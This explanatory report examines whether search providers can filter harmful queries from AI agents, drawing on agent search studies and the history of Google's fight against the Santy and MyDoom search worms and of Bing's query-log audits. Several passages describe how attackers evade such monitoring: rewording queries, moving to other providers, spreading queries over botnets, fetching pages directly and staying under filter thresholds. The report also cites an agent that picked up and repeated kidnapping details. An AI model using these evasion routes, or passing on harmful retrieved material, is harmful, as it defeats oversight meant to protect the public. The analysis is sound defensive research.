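# Search providers as a safety chokepoint for AI agents that browse the web

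## How AI agents search the web and what a search provider can see

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as web search. Agents generally have no copy of the web, so an agent that needs a page whose address it doesn't have sends a query to a search provider. A search provider is a company that answers web queries from its own index (a stored, searchable copy of the web) or by reselling another company's results. Agents usually send these queries through a search API, an interface that lets software submit queries and receive results. According to *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), search systems now receive a mix of queries from people and agents, and the human share is shrinking fast.

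If a few companies answer the queries of very many agents, search could be a chokepoint, meaning a service that so many actors depend on that a control there reaches most of them. Whether search providers should use that position to stop automated searches that serve a harmful purpose depends largely on how an agent searches and how little of its task the provider sees.

### One task, step by step

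OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on certain immune cells. The model must first decide whether to search. It probably will for this question, since the answer changes from month to month, but models differ widely in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on the same 1,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

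The model then writes a query. In OpenAI's example, it shortens the researcher's sentence to "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Models normally shorten prompts this way. Amani and colleagues also analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People typing into a search engine typically use two to four. The model can also draw on earlier parts of the conversation and, if the user has switched memory on, on saved facts such as a vegan diet.

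The agent's software sends the search API the query, a few settings and a key that identifies the paying account. In Microsoft's manual for one such API, *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools*, the settings are the number of results (five by default, fifty at most), the age of the pages, the national market and the language. The API returns a list of addresses with titles and extracts. Amani and colleagues counted an average of about 5 addresses per query on DeepSeek and 14 on ChatGPT.

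After reading the results, the model either answers or searches again. In the example, ChatGPT's follow-up query is "CHS-114 conference 2025", where CHS-114 is the code name of a candidate drug. OpenAI says such follow-ups may go to other search providers, in which case the second provider receives only the new query and not what led to it. The number of searches depends on the task. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude's search function, gives typical figures of one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for research that compares several things. The agent may also fetch some pages in full from the sites that host them. Finally, the model writes an answer with citations, which cover only a small share of the results. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the addresses its searches had returned, and Grok cited 1.8%.

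*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this loop. At each step the model receives a context C, which contains its instructions, the user's request, and all earlier reasoning, queries and retrieved documents. It returns either reasoning and a new query q, or a final answer o. If it returns a query, the retriever finds a set of documents R(q), which are added to C for the next step. The model uses all of C to write q, but the search provider receives only q.

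### Who sees what

Five parties can take part in the CCR8 task, though one company may play several roles. OpenAI, for instance, develops the model behind ChatGPT and operates the agent.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, if it also runs the model | The request, the conversation, the queries, the results, the answer | What the user does afterwards |
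| Agent operator | The user's account, the task, the queries, the answer | Sometimes the raw search results |
| Search API | Query text, key or address, timing, settings, results | The user, the purpose, the use of the results |
| Owner of the index, if a different company | Query text and the address of the reseller's server | The reseller's customer, and everyone behind that customer |
| Page host | The visit to its page, the visitor's address | The query and the task |

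When an operator downloads an open model and runs it on their own machines, they can see everything the model does, but its developer can't see any of it.

The company that sells a search API may not own the index behind it. Bryk (2025) writes in *Zero Data Retention across Exa Search Products* that most search providers pass each query to a remote server running Google in a browser and send Google's results back. Brave, a browser company with its own index of more than 35 billion pages, gives a similar account of what it calls scraper APIs. Exa and Brave both sell rival products, so they have an interest in describing other providers this way. Where their account is accurate, the search provider knows the customer but does not control the index, and the index owner cannot tell whose query it is answering.

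*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) examines agent searches from the provider's side, using 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search API for researchers. Each record held a serial number, an IP address, the query, the number of documents wanted, a setting for search effort, the choice of document collection and the time. The records did not include the agent's model, prompt or memory. They also lacked any sign of whether the search had helped, because an agent takes the whole list of results instead of clicking on one as a person would.

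Commercial providers know more about the account but don't learn any more about the task. Brave holds the API customer's name, email address, key, IP address and some payment details, and keeps queries for up to 90 days, but says it cannot identify which end user made a given query. (A customer can also pay per request in cryptocurrency, using a wallet address instead of a key.) According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, queries sent to Bing from those workspaces carry no user, account, device or session identifiers and no IP address. Microsoft likewise says that Bing treats each query from Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as anonymous. A large number of people can therefore share one key, and a provider that throttles that key slows searches for all of them.

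A search provider can see the order and timing of queries. In the sessions that Ning and colleagues studied, 56% of the gaps between queries lasted ten seconds or less and 89% lasted under a minute. But agents send queries in fast, parallel bursts, so the researchers had to reconstruct these sessions by grouping each address's queries by similarity of meaning, with a ten-minute cutoff. Nearly half of the resulting sessions contained only one query, and so had no sequence to examine. The 14.44 million requests came from only 558 addresses, and sorting would presumably be even harder when a chatbot company sends all its users' questions through one account.

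### Three routes to a page

Everything so far concerns the search API, where the provider at least knows that a program is sending the queries and can usually hold the account holder responsible.

An agent can also use an ordinary search page, typing into the box and reading the screen as a person would. The provider then receives no API key and must first work out whether the visitor is a program. Brave uses IP addresses to detect bots on its public search page and deletes the addresses within seconds, so it has little to link one day's queries to the next day's.

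Direct fetching bypasses search. An agent that already has an address, from its user, from the model's training data or from a link on another page, can open it, and only the page's host learns of the visit, not a search provider. When a question to ChatGPT leads to such a visit, OpenAI identifies the visitor as "ChatGPT-User", and it tells site owners that robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should leave alone, may not apply. Some developers restrict direct fetching. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude may open only addresses that the user has supplied or that earlier searches and fetches have returned. Anthropic adopted the rule to keep data from leaking out through invented addresses, but it also makes the agent more dependent on search. The rule applies only to users of that tool, so an operator who writes a separate fetching program can have it open any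 address.

### What the proposal is

The proposal has two parts. A search provider would examine automated queries, one at a time or in sequence, for patterns that indicate a harmful purpose. On finding one, it would do one or more of the following:

- refuse to answer, by means of a query filter, a rule or classifier that decides from the query whether to answer it;
- answer but leave certain pages out, by means of a result filter, which removes them whatever the query was;
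- throttle the account or address, that is, slow or cap its queries without refusing them all;
- return a warning;
- report the matter to the agent's operator or to the authorities.

Some of these responses do more harm than others when used by mistake. Throttling a researcher wastes some of their time, but reporting them to the police may harm them much more. Warnings also work differently when an agent does the searching. A person who types a query sees the warning on the search page, but a warning in an API response goes into the model's context, and a person reads it only if the agent passes it on.

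At least three kinds of harm might justify such a scheme, and they leave different traces. In the first, an attacker looks for websites that run a particular piece of vulnerable software. The query often contains a distinctive string from that software's pages, and the attacker needs many results, so both wording and volume can reveal the search's purpose.

Someone looking for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a poison or a weapon, may need only one good page, and the query that finds it can be identical to one from a student, a doctor or a novelist. The number of queries therefore doesn't help a search provider recognize harmful intent, and their wording helps little.

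With illegal material, especially images of child sexual abuse, the page itself is harmful. A provider can remove a known page from its results without judging why someone searched for it, so filtering results can prevent much of the harm. Evidence that filtering works for one of these harms is therefore weak evidence that it works for the other two.

### For and against

The best argument for putting controls at the search provider is that they don't depend on the good behaviour of anyone upstream. A developer can train a model to refuse, but a user may strip that training out of an open model, and a malicious operator will not police its own agent. Both still need a way to find information. Brave says it supplies search results to most of the ten leading language models, so one company's decision could affect a large part of the market. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points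 out that agent developers don't control how search results are ranked. The provider can remove a page from the results of every agent it serves. Queries also give some warning of harmful answers. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, agents that issued unsafe queries later gave harmful answers substantially more often than agents whose queries were all safe. Providers such as Microsoft already use account keys to limit the rate of queries, so part of the system needed for these controls exists.

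The search provider has to judge purpose from less information than the agent's operator has. Zhan and colleagues describe a user who asks how to kidnap someone in New York. The agent searches for "kidnapping cases in New York 2024", perhaps to explain the legal consequences, then picks up operational details from the pages it retrieves and repeats them. A local reporter could have written the same query, so a filter that blocked it to prevent this harm would block the reporter too. A provider can just as easily block a safety researcher's query because it looks alarming on its own. A determined operator, meanwhile, can reword the query, spread a task over several providers or fetch pages directly. When blocked users or programs move to another provider or route, this is called displacement, and the people most worth stopping have the most reason to try it. The model's developer or the agent's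 operator may be better placed to intervene if they can see the whole conversation, though this doesn't help when the operator is the one causing harm.

How much weight to give the reporter's lost search depends on how often a filter makes each kind of mistake. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 queries, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are harmless, and its filter flags 80 of the harmful queries and 198 of the harmless ones. Recall, the share of harmful queries that the filter catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless queries that it wrongly flags, is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged queries that are harmful, is 80 out of 278, or about 29%. Most of the flagged queries are therefore harmless, even though the filter flags only a small share of harmless queries, and the same filter's precision would be lower still if harmful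 queries made up less than 1% of the total.

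## Google and the search worms, 2004 to 2006

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Many worms of the early 2000s looked for victims by trying internet addresses at random, and defenders learned to recognise and slow this scanning. In 2004, worms appeared that used a search engine to find victims. *Search Worms*, by Provos, McClain and Wang (2006), describes how Google, where all three worked, tried to stop them.

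Google had several advantages against the worms. They sent many similar queries, and antivirus companies had copies of the programs and could tell Google exactly what the queries were for. A search provider monitoring AI agents will rarely have outside experts who can explain the purpose of the agents' queries.

### MyDoom.O, July 2004

MyDoom.O (some antivirus firms called it MyDoom.M) spread by email on 26 July 2004. The message appeared to come from a support department and had a program attached. When someone opened the attachment, the program collected email addresses from the hard disk, as earlier versions had done. It then used a search engine to find more addresses at the same domains (the part after the @). According to Provos and colleagues, it used Google 45% of the time, Lycos 22.5%, Yahoo 20% and Altavista 12.5%.

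The worm infected about 60,000 machines in less than eight hours. At the peak, the infected machines attempted more than 30,000 queries a second on Google. Google's normal traffic was 200 million queries a day, or about 2,300 a second, according to a BBC report forwarded to a security mailing list (lee, 2004, *Google recovers after virus hits*). The worm was therefore attempting about thirteen times the usual load.

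SANS Internet Storm Center's *MyDoom-O hits search engines hard* (2004) explains that each of the worm's queries included the infected machine's browser version, so it looked like a request from that machine's owner. Google's system for detecting abnormal traffic nevertheless refused most of these queries. Some people in Britain, France and the United States still got error pages, and in Britain the problem lasted from about 4:30 to 8 p.m.

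*MyDoom Variant Zaps Search Engines, E-Mail* (Fisher, 2004) reports a Google spokesman's statement that the slowness was brief, but that "a small percentage" of users and networks with the virus had trouble for longer. Google gave no reason for the longer trouble. Blocking by IP address would explain it, since blocking an infected network's address stops everyone who shares that address from searching, not just the worm.

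In July, Google was defending its own service at least as much as the people whose addresses the worm was collecting. Five months later, it had to decide how to respond to a worm that mainly threatened other people's websites.

### Santy, December 2004

Santy attacked web servers that ran phpBB, a popular free program for discussion forums, and spread without anyone opening an attachment. It used a flaw for which a fix had been available since 18 November. The worm searched Google for forum pages, tried the flaw on the sites in the results, and installed a copy of itself wherever the attack worked. Each copy then ran its own searches. *Google smacks down Santy worm* (Roberts, 2004) points out that Santy had no scanner, so it couldn't find new victims if Google stopped answering its queries.

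The antivirus company F-Secure announced the Santy worm at 15:12 GMT on 21 December. Four hours later its research director, Mikko Hypponen (2004), wrote in *News from the Lab* that Google could end the outbreak at once by not answering the worm's queries. He had spent hours trying to reach the right people at Google, and he asked his readers for contacts. Google began refusing the queries around midnight. F-Secure sent one of them from its laboratory and got an error page. Hypponen thought the filter looked at the search terms together with the User-Agent, the line in each request that identifies the sending software. Google's security team told him that a seven-hour response was "not outrageous" but that the company could and should do better. By then, the worm had been spreading for at least a day and a half.

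Nobody knows how many sites the worm reached. Newspapers reported up to 40,000, apparently based on searches for text the worm left on defaced forums. Hypponen found that Microsoft's search engine listed a total of 29,000 such pages but displayed only 153. Provos and colleagues counted about 4,000 internet addresses for each of the three earliest variants, but one address can host many forums.

Antivirus companies credited Google with ending the first outbreak. Provos and colleagues instead say the first variant levelled off suddenly because the site from which it downloaded its code was overloaded. But Hypponen describes the first Santy as copying itself from victim to victim in small pieces, so the two accounts may concern different versions. Google refused the test query and the worm had no other way to find targets, which is good evidence that Google's filter stopped the version F-Secure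 examined.

### The move to other search engines

Kaspersky Lab, another antivirus company, warned on 22 December that the worm's author could switch to Microsoft's or Yahoo's search. *Google Nukes Santy Worm, But Threat Remains* (Naraine, 2004) reported the warning and added that the worm's source code was already public. Four days later, the security firm Symantec described a variant that searched with AOL or Yahoo. *Google worm targets AOL, Yahoo* (Festa, 2004) reported that another variant went back to Google and two more used Google's Brazilian site.

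On 26 December, F-Secure found that the new variants' AOL searches failed while their Yahoo searches worked. AOL got its results from Google, and AOL's spokesman told Festa that Google's measures protected AOL too, though he was less sure when he spoke to Gray (2004, *Santy Worm Moves On*). Yahoo had stopped using Google's technology that February. It told Gray it had acted against the worm on 24 December, two days before F-Secure saw the worm's searches still working there. A block by the owner of an index can therefore reach the companies that resell its results, but a rival with its own index has to be persuaded separately.

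It is less clear how much damage this displacement did. Yahoo reported "very little impact", and on 27 December Hypponen found fewer than 100 machines on the chat channel the operators used to run their network. Yet Provos and colleagues counted about as many addresses for the second and third variants as for the first, which suggests that the later variants spread just as widely despite Google's block on the first. Their count built up over days, whereas the chat channel showed only the machines connected at one moment.

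On December 31, Hypponen reported a worm that used search engines to find vulnerable forums and then tried to repair them. He did not think it beneficial, since nobody knew whether its repair was safe and its requests were overloading forums that needed no repair. A search provider that looked only at the queries would have had trouble telling this worm's purpose from Santy's.

### Searches refused by mistake

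Worm writers and curious researchers soon found that they could get a query past the filter by rewording it, and Google widened the filter in response. In *Google Getting (even) smarter*, Zlatin-Amishav (2005) reported to a mailing list in February that one workaround had stopped working but others still worked. The wider filter also refused much simpler searches. Another member of the list had such searches refused on several internet connections, after checking for viruses and finding none.

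The error page made matters worse by telling these people that a virus or spyware was sending the requests and that their computer or network appeared to be infected. Techdirt's *Google Falsely Accusing People Of Having Spyware?* (2005) reported a complaint that Google was blacklisting legitimate users. In the Firefox bug report *search string starting "phpbb..." in searchbar returns 403 from google*, vickery described typing the forum program's name into the browser's search box and getting the virus message. The same search worked from Google's home page, so vickery at first blamed Firefox. Forum owners looking for the fix that would have kept Santy out might well have typed the same word and got the same message.

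In *Google as Application FireWall*, Bayora (2005) argued that if Google blocks searches, its users must know what it blocks, when and why. Publishing the rules would also have shown worm authors what to avoid. But Bayora doubted that secrecy would delay them for long, since a worm could search for a broad, innocent-looking set of pages and pick out the forums itself. That would put more load on the search engine than the original queries did. Rival engines still answered most of the searches that Google blocked.

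Others objected on principle. Zimmer (2006), in *Google Blocking Certain Searches*, relayed the worry that a company that blocks searches for vulnerable servers might go on to block searches for steroids, gun shows or pornography. He accepted that the forum query had no use except to do harm, but still defended a "right to search for the wrong things". The Firefox report weakens his concession that the blocked query had no harmless use, because the filter had spread from the worm's own queries to searches for the name alone of a program that many people used.

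Google had already put its detection system to a second, commercial use. In March 2005, a company representative quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Fights Viruses and Automated Query Tools* (2005) said that the virus page had begun as a notice to owners of infected machines. The improved software also caught rank checkers, programs that website owners use to see how high their pages appear in the results.

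### Flagging addresses and learning signatures

By 2006 Google's researchers had a three-step defence. It flagged the addresses that sent odd queries, used those queries to identify what the worm's traffic looked like, and then changed what the index returned.

The paper describes one possible way to flag addresses but doesn't disclose how Google did it. Worms often put random numbers or version numbers into their queries so that each query brings back new victims. A provider can look up how common each word is in past queries and score a new query by its rarest word. If that word appears in 1 past query out of 10 million, the score is 1 in 10 million. The provider flags an address that sends too many queries with very low scores. When Google flags an address, it asks the sender to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a person and hard for a program. If the address keeps sending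 queries without solving it, Google saves them as samples of bad traffic.

A person whom Google has wrongly flagged can solve the CAPTCHA and continue searching, so mistakes do little harm. The CAPTCHA would be much less useful with AI agents, because harmless traffic also comes from programs, and a puzzle that stopped all programs would stop a biotech researcher's agent along with an attacker's.

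Blocking shared IP addresses caused trouble for human users too. Google's *The reason behind the "We're sorry..." message* (2007) explained that one infected computer could trigger the message for a whole network. In the comments, an administrator whose servers carried the traffic of about 15,000 people reported that the message appeared intermittently for all of them. A company with 2,500 users redirected every Google request to Microsoft's search after failing to reach anyone at Google, and a library that had to send its traffic through a filtering server was considering leaving Google as well. Some people reported being refused without being offered a CAPTCHA. These comments can't be used to estimate a false positive rate, since people who had no trouble had no reason to write, and some of the networks may really have had an infected machine. But a similar problem could arise if a search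 provider throttled an API key that a chatbot company uses for all its customers.

For the second step, Google adapted Polygraph, a system that other researchers had built to recognise ordinary worms. In a test on a Santy variant from 2005, Provos and colleagues took about one million bad queries from flagged addresses and ten million good ones from the previous day's traffic. The method works as follows:

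1. Find pieces of text that recur in the bad queries, and drop any that appear in fewer than 5% of them. This left 56 pieces.
2. Treat each distinct bad query as a first signature, meaning a list of such pieces in a fixed order.
3. Merge pairs of signatures by keeping only the pieces they share in the same order, and prefer the merger that matches the fewest good queries.
4. Stop when further merging would match too many good queries.

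The merging took 85 machines about 25 minutes. One of the resulting signatures matched about 75% of the bad queries and none of the ten million good ones. The true rate of wrong matches could still be as high as about three in ten million, or up to about 60 wrong refusals a day at 200 million daily queries. That would be a very good result for any query filter.

Two features of the test make the method look better than it is. The bad queries all came from addresses that the first step had already caught, so the 75% doesn't cover worm queries that the first step missed. Santy's queries also had an unusual machine-generated structure that few other queries shared. The researchers noticed that even a signature much broader than necessary would have matched almost no normal queries. A harmful request in plain words, such as a search for recent kidnappings in New York, has no such structure to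 match.

### Why signatures did not last

Provos and colleagues called query signatures only a temporary measure because a search worm's query needs no fixed part. Forum pages contain many standard phrases, so quite different queries return nearly the same list of sites. Polygraph, by contrast, was made for worms that must send certain bytes to exploit a flaw. Those bytes stay the same however much the worm's author disguises the rest, so a signature can match them.

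The researchers collected Santy variants with a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attacks, and compared their code. A typical variant differed from its closest relative by 264 lines, and the most common changes were new search queries and download sites. Some worm writers kept revising their versions for more than six months. The researchers later found infected machines that took their queries directly from an operator over a chat channel. The operator could replace a blocked query by typing a new one, while Google needed about 25 minutes of computing to learn a new signature.

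Blocking only part of a worm's traffic can even help it spread. Provos and colleagues simulated a variant called Santy.C with and without a system that cuts off flagged addresses. In the median of thirty runs, the worm infected twice as many machines with blocking as without it.

Cutting off most infected machines from search helped Santy.C keep spreading, because it kept the worm's download site from being overloaded. Each attack made the victim download the worm, even if the victim already had it, because the worm checked for an earlier infection only after the download. Search engines rank their results, so the same popular forums came up repeatedly. Without this limit on searching, more and more downloads went to machines that already had the worm as the infection grew, until the site could no longer cope and the spread stopped. When the search engine cut off most infected machines after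 a few queries each, there were far fewer of these repeat downloads. The site kept working, and the few machines that could still search went on finding new victims.

The simulation modeled one badly designed worm. A worm that passed its code directly from victim to victim would have no download site to overload, so blocking some of its queries should slow it down. Still, the simulation shows that a provider can't measure its success by the number of queries it refuses.

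### Filtering by results

In the third step, which Provos and colleagues preferred, Google uses a single bit to record whether each page it indexes is on a server with a known flaw. Most pages on these servers are ordinary forum discussions that people want to read, so Google removes them from the results only when a search returns suspiciously many at once, whatever the wording of the query.

Suppose a query returns n results, of which e carry the tag, and the tagged pages sit on h different hosts. The rule treats the query as a worm's if both of these hold:

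e/n ≥ α and h ≥ β

Here α is the lowest suspicious share of tagged results and β the lowest suspicious number of hosts. The researchers found that values of 0.3 to 0.7 for α and 3 to 10 for β worked well. If both conditions hold, the search engine takes out the tagged pages and shows the rest. Take a page of 50 results, with α at 0.5 and β at 5:

| Invented example | Tagged results (e) | Hosts (h) | e/n | What the user gets |
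|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worm looking for forums to attack | 30 | 12 | 0.60 | The 20 untagged results |
| A person looking for help with forum software | 10 | 8 | 0.20 | All 50 results |
| A person searching within one unpatched forum | 50 | 1 | 1.00 | All 50 results |
| A worm that mixes its targets with other pages | 24 | 24 | 0.48 | All 50 results |

The third example is the reason for β. Without it, the rule would empty the page for anyone who searched a single vulnerable site.

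A mistake under this rule removes some of the user's results instead of blocking the whole search, and the user isn't told that their computer has a virus. Rewording the query doesn't help the worm if the search still returns the same vulnerable sites. A provider can also tag the affected pages as soon as researchers discover a flaw, before anyone has written a worm to exploit it.

The last example in the table shows a weakness in the rule. Because the rule needs both conditions, a worm can escape by keeping the share of tagged results down, and then it gets up to 24 new targets from each page. Lowering α to 0.3 would still allow 14. Provos and colleagues write that β limits how many hosts a worm can infect while staying below the thresholds, but that is true only of a worm that escapes by keeping its number of hosts down. The paper reports no recall or false positive rate, so it isn't clear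 how often the rule would misclassify real searches.

The researchers also acknowledge that Google must know about a flaw before it can tag the pages, and that it can use only the first two steps against a new one. MyDoom.O was even harder to stop because it searched for email addresses, and far more pages contain those than run vulnerable software. For such worms, the search engine would also have to check the extract shown with each result and leave out those that contain an address.

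The rule also works better against a worm than against a patient human attacker, who may need only a few sites at a time. In 2009, the Cambridge researchers Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton studied websites that criminals had broken into and used for phishing pages, fake pages that collect passwords. They examined visitor statistics that 2,486 sites had left open to anyone, and Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evil Searching* summarises the results. On 204 machines, visitors had arrived through searches for particular vulnerable software or for traces of earlier break-ins, and nearly all of these searches happened around the time of the attack. Moore and Clayton treated their figure of 18% for the share of such machines as a minimum, because a program that reads the results without clicking on them leaves no record at the site. Only the search provider could have seen those unrecorded searches, and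 to find them it would have had to look through its query logs for attacks that nobody had yet described, as Microsoft's researchers later did with Bing's.

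## Finding attackers in Bing's query logs, 2009 to 2013

When Google fought Santy, antivirus companies could tell it what the worm's queries were for. A few years later, researchers at Microsoft and several universities searched the query logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for attackers' queries that nobody had reported yet. The logs recorded each query, who sent it and when, and the results it returned.

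The fullest account of the method is *Searching the Searchers with SearchAudit* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2010). The system started with a few known malicious queries and used the log to find millions more. The researchers checked these mostly by testing whether programs rather than people had sent them. That shortcut was reasonable in 2009, but it doesn't work for a search provider whose customers include many AI agents.

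### From 500 queries to 4 million

The researchers had log samples from February 2009, when Bing was still called Live Search, and from December 2009 and January 2010. Each month's sample covered about 2 billion result pages. For each page, the log included the query, time, IP address, results and any clicks. It also included scrambled versions of the browser's description and its cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser to recognise it on the next visit.

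The first queries came from milw0rm.com, a hacker site that listed searches for finding vulnerable websites. The researchers copied 500 of them and looked for exact matches in the February log. They found 122 of the 500, sent from 174 IP addresses.

An attacker who sends one such query probably sends others, so SearchAudit next collected every other query sent from those addresses on the same day. It stopped at one day because internet providers often reassign addresses, and the next day's queries might come from someone else.

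Some of the addresses belonged to proxies, which relay many people's traffic. SearchAudit treated an address as a proxy if it sent more than 1,000 queries in a day and at least five of its 100 most popular queries were also among the 100 most popular in its part of the internet. Leaving out proxies saved computing time, and the researchers estimated that it lost less than 3% of the distinct malicious queries.

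That left 800 distinct queries, from which a program generated regular expressions, patterns that can each match many different strings. One of SearchAudit's expressions matched part of the address of pages made with Joomla, a program for building websites, followed by an instruction to search only sites with a certain ending, such as .cn. It would still match an attacker's queries if the attacker switched from one country's sites to another's.

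The program also scored each expression by how likely it was to match a random string. SearchAudit kept those that scored below 0.6, about a fifth of them. The Joomla expression scored 0.06. SearchAudit dropped another that scored 0.78 and matched little more than the word "comment".

Finally, SearchAudit ran the remaining expressions over the whole month's log and used the queries they matched as new seeds. The first loop raised the number of addresses from 1,001 to almost 40,000. Two more loops added only about 1,300, so the researchers used just one loop.

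| Stage, February 2009 | Searches | Distinct queries | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed queries found in the log | 122,529 | 122 | 174 |
| With other queries from the same addresses | 216,000 | 800 | 264 |
| After matching regular expressions | 297,181 | 3,560 | 1,001 |
| After one loop | 8,992,839 | 542,505 | 39,969 |

Over the three months, SearchAudit flagged more than 4 million distinct queries, which produced over 17 million result pages. December accounted for 3.96 million of the distinct queries, although it had fewer flagged searches than February. Some attackers had begun adding a random dictionary word to each query instead of requesting more pages of results, so the number of distinct queries is a poor measure of the number of attacks.

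The researchers also tested how much the results depended on the seeds. Using only the 100 seeds milw0rm had posted before 2009, SearchAudit recovered all 122 seeds, including the 22 the site posted later. With a random quarter of the seeds, it recovered 88.5%. A provider can therefore find some attack queries before hackers publish them. But these percentages don't measure recall for malicious queries in general, because all the seeds came from one site and other attackers may search differently.

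### What the searches were for

People did most of the next stage by hand, reading the expressions to work out what the senders wanted. The seeds were searches for websites to break into, but 5.8 million of the 9 million searches flagged in February were for forums where the senders could post advertising. SearchAudit had found these by tracing other searches from the attackers' machines.

The same process can start from abusive searches and end up matching harmless ones. One of the forum expressions matched "yabb", the name of a forum program, followed by any word of 4 to 14 letters. A YaBB forum owner's search for "yabb templates" would have matched it, much as phpBB users ran into Google's filter.

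The forum spammers also became harder to catch by counting queries per address. In February 2009, 22,466 addresses sent an average of about 260 forum searches each. In January 2010, 31,071 addresses sent an average of about 18 each. A provider that throttled busy addresses would have caught far fewer of the later searches. The security firm Imperva described a similar problem in iTnews' *Botnets go search crazy*, saying that attackers got around address-based blocking by spreading their queries over botnets (networks of infected machines controlled by one person).

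In a third case, the queries came from the victims of a phishing scheme. Criminals sent people links to supposed party pictures through Windows Live Messenger, Microsoft's chat service. The links led to a fake login page that collected the victim's password and then forwarded the victim to Bing's image results for "party". Refusing these queries would not have protected the passwords, which the criminals had already collected. The researchers traced the scheme through the referrer, a field in the browser's request that gives the address of the previous page, and found more than 400 phishing domains. The agent requests that Ning and colleagues studied had no referrer field.

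### Testing the accuracy claim

John and colleagues could not calculate their false positive rate, because nobody knew which queries in the log were harmless. They claimed it was low because over 99% of the flagged queries had several features typical of bots (programs that search automatically), while less than 2% of normal users' queries did.

The researchers compared the flagged queries with those of people who searched for popular terms such as "facebook" and "craigslist". The paper's main figures are that 98.8% of the flagged queries and 2.7% of the ordinary ones came without cookies, although one of its tables gives 87.5% for the flagged queries. Almost none of the flagged searches led to a click, while more than 85% of the ordinary ones did. The average gap between queries from the same address was about 7 seconds for the flagged group and over 2.5 hours for ordinary users.

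The cookie check is also partly circular. The researchers chose the cut-off score of 0.6 because expressions scoring below it matched almost only searches without an older cookie, so it is unsurprising that the resulting queries lacked one too.

Even if every flagged query came from a program, the program may have had a harmless purpose. In *A Large-scale Study of Automated Web Search Traffic*, Buehrer, Stokes and Chellapilla examined about 100 million requests that a large search engine received on one day in August 2007. They wrote that most reasons for automated searching were benign. One bot they found was a rank checker that sent a query about every 7 seconds for six hours, the same pace as SearchAudit's supposed attackers. Another appeared to be looking for financial news about particular companies.

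A search provider can find out whether a user is a person much more easily than it can find out what a bot is for. In *Large-scale Bot Detection for Search Engines*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2010) used CAPTCHAs to label users of Microsoft's search engine. In one week of July 2009, the engine challenged fewer than 1% of users, and over 99.9% of those never responded. The researchers labeled users who solved the CAPTCHA as humans and the most suspicious of those who ignored it as bots. A provider can collect many labels this way with little effort, but they don't distinguish an attacker's bot from one that checks search rankings.

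John and colleagues did make some checks that came closer to harm:

- They searched for each flagged query together with the words "dork" (hackers' slang for such a query) or "vulnerability". For 73% of the queries, the results included at least one of 50 security or hacker sites. The added words would tend to bring up such sites anyway, and the paper gives no figure for ordinary queries.
- About 5% of the domains that a sample of the queries returned were on lists of known phishing or malware sites. The paper calls this significantly higher than for other sites but doesn't give the other rates.
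- They added a quotation mark to 14,500 of the web addresses in the results to see whether it caused a database error. It did for 12%, a strong sign that an attacker could slip commands into the site's database. There was no comparison group here either.
- About 12% of the addresses that searched for forums were also in the records of Project Honey Pot, a network of decoy web pages that catches spammers. Among addresses that sent normal queries, the share was 0.5%.

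The last check is the most convincing, because it uses evidence from outside the search log and has a comparison group. An address that searched for forums was about 24 times as likely to be on the spam list as an ordinary address. The check still doesn't measure the filter's precision, because the other 88% may have spammed sites outside the network, as the researchers suggest, or some may not have spammed at all.

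### What the bots were looking for

*SBotMiner* (Yu, Xie and Ke, 2010) started from automated searching in general instead of known attack queries. It looked for bots that each searched too slowly for a provider to notice them individually. According to Microsoft's patent application for the method, *Large Scale Search Bot Detection* (Behr, Ke and colleagues, 2011), the system first compares what users click on after a query with what earlier users clicked on after the same query. It then examines the users behind the unusual clicks to find groups that act together. In samples from two months, SBotMiner attributed 123 million result pages to bots, or 3.8% of the traffic. Yu and colleagues thought that a large fraction of this bot traffic "may be associated" with phishing, attacks on websites and other malicious activity.

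In *Intention and Origination*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2013) tried to work out what such bots were used for. Their system, SBotScope, took as input the queries that Bing's own detector had labelled as automated, which numbered 3.06 billion in a 16-day sample from May 2011 and 3.20 billion in another from October.

Bot owners often pad their queries with random words, so SBotScope looked for combinations of up to four words that recurred in many bot queries. It dropped combinations that were too general or too popular with ordinary users. This reduced billions of queries to under a million patterns. It then joined patterns that shared words and grouped the results into 50 topics by which words tended to appear together. People could then read the topics and name them.

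Searches for vulnerable websites were the largest topic, at 32.8% of bot queries. Another 11% were for email addresses or other account information. Free downloads made up 3.6%, and fashion, used cars and news together made up 3.4%.

If the 32.8% is right, bots sent around a billion searches for vulnerable sites in each sample. But the figure depends on Bing's detector and on keywords such as "php", "powered" and "forum". One of the main patterns in the vulnerability topic was just "aspx", "html" and "php". These are common file types on the web, and a program collecting pages for a harmless reason might well search for them. Zhang and colleagues had no independent record of the bots' purposes to test the topics against.

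Even if these figures are accurate, a provider that refused every bot would have refused mostly queries on other topics, because the two suspicious topics made up about 44% of the total.

Two groups of machines in the study show the difficulty. In the first, 446 addresses at a hosting company sent 873,064 queries about 354,709 people. Each machine searched for a name, then for the same name with extra conditions. The traffic rose and fell with the time of day, so the researchers suspected that real users were requesting background checks through some service. In the second group, 41 addresses at another hosting company sent about 6,000 queries each for pages "powered by" particular software, apparently to find vulnerable sites.

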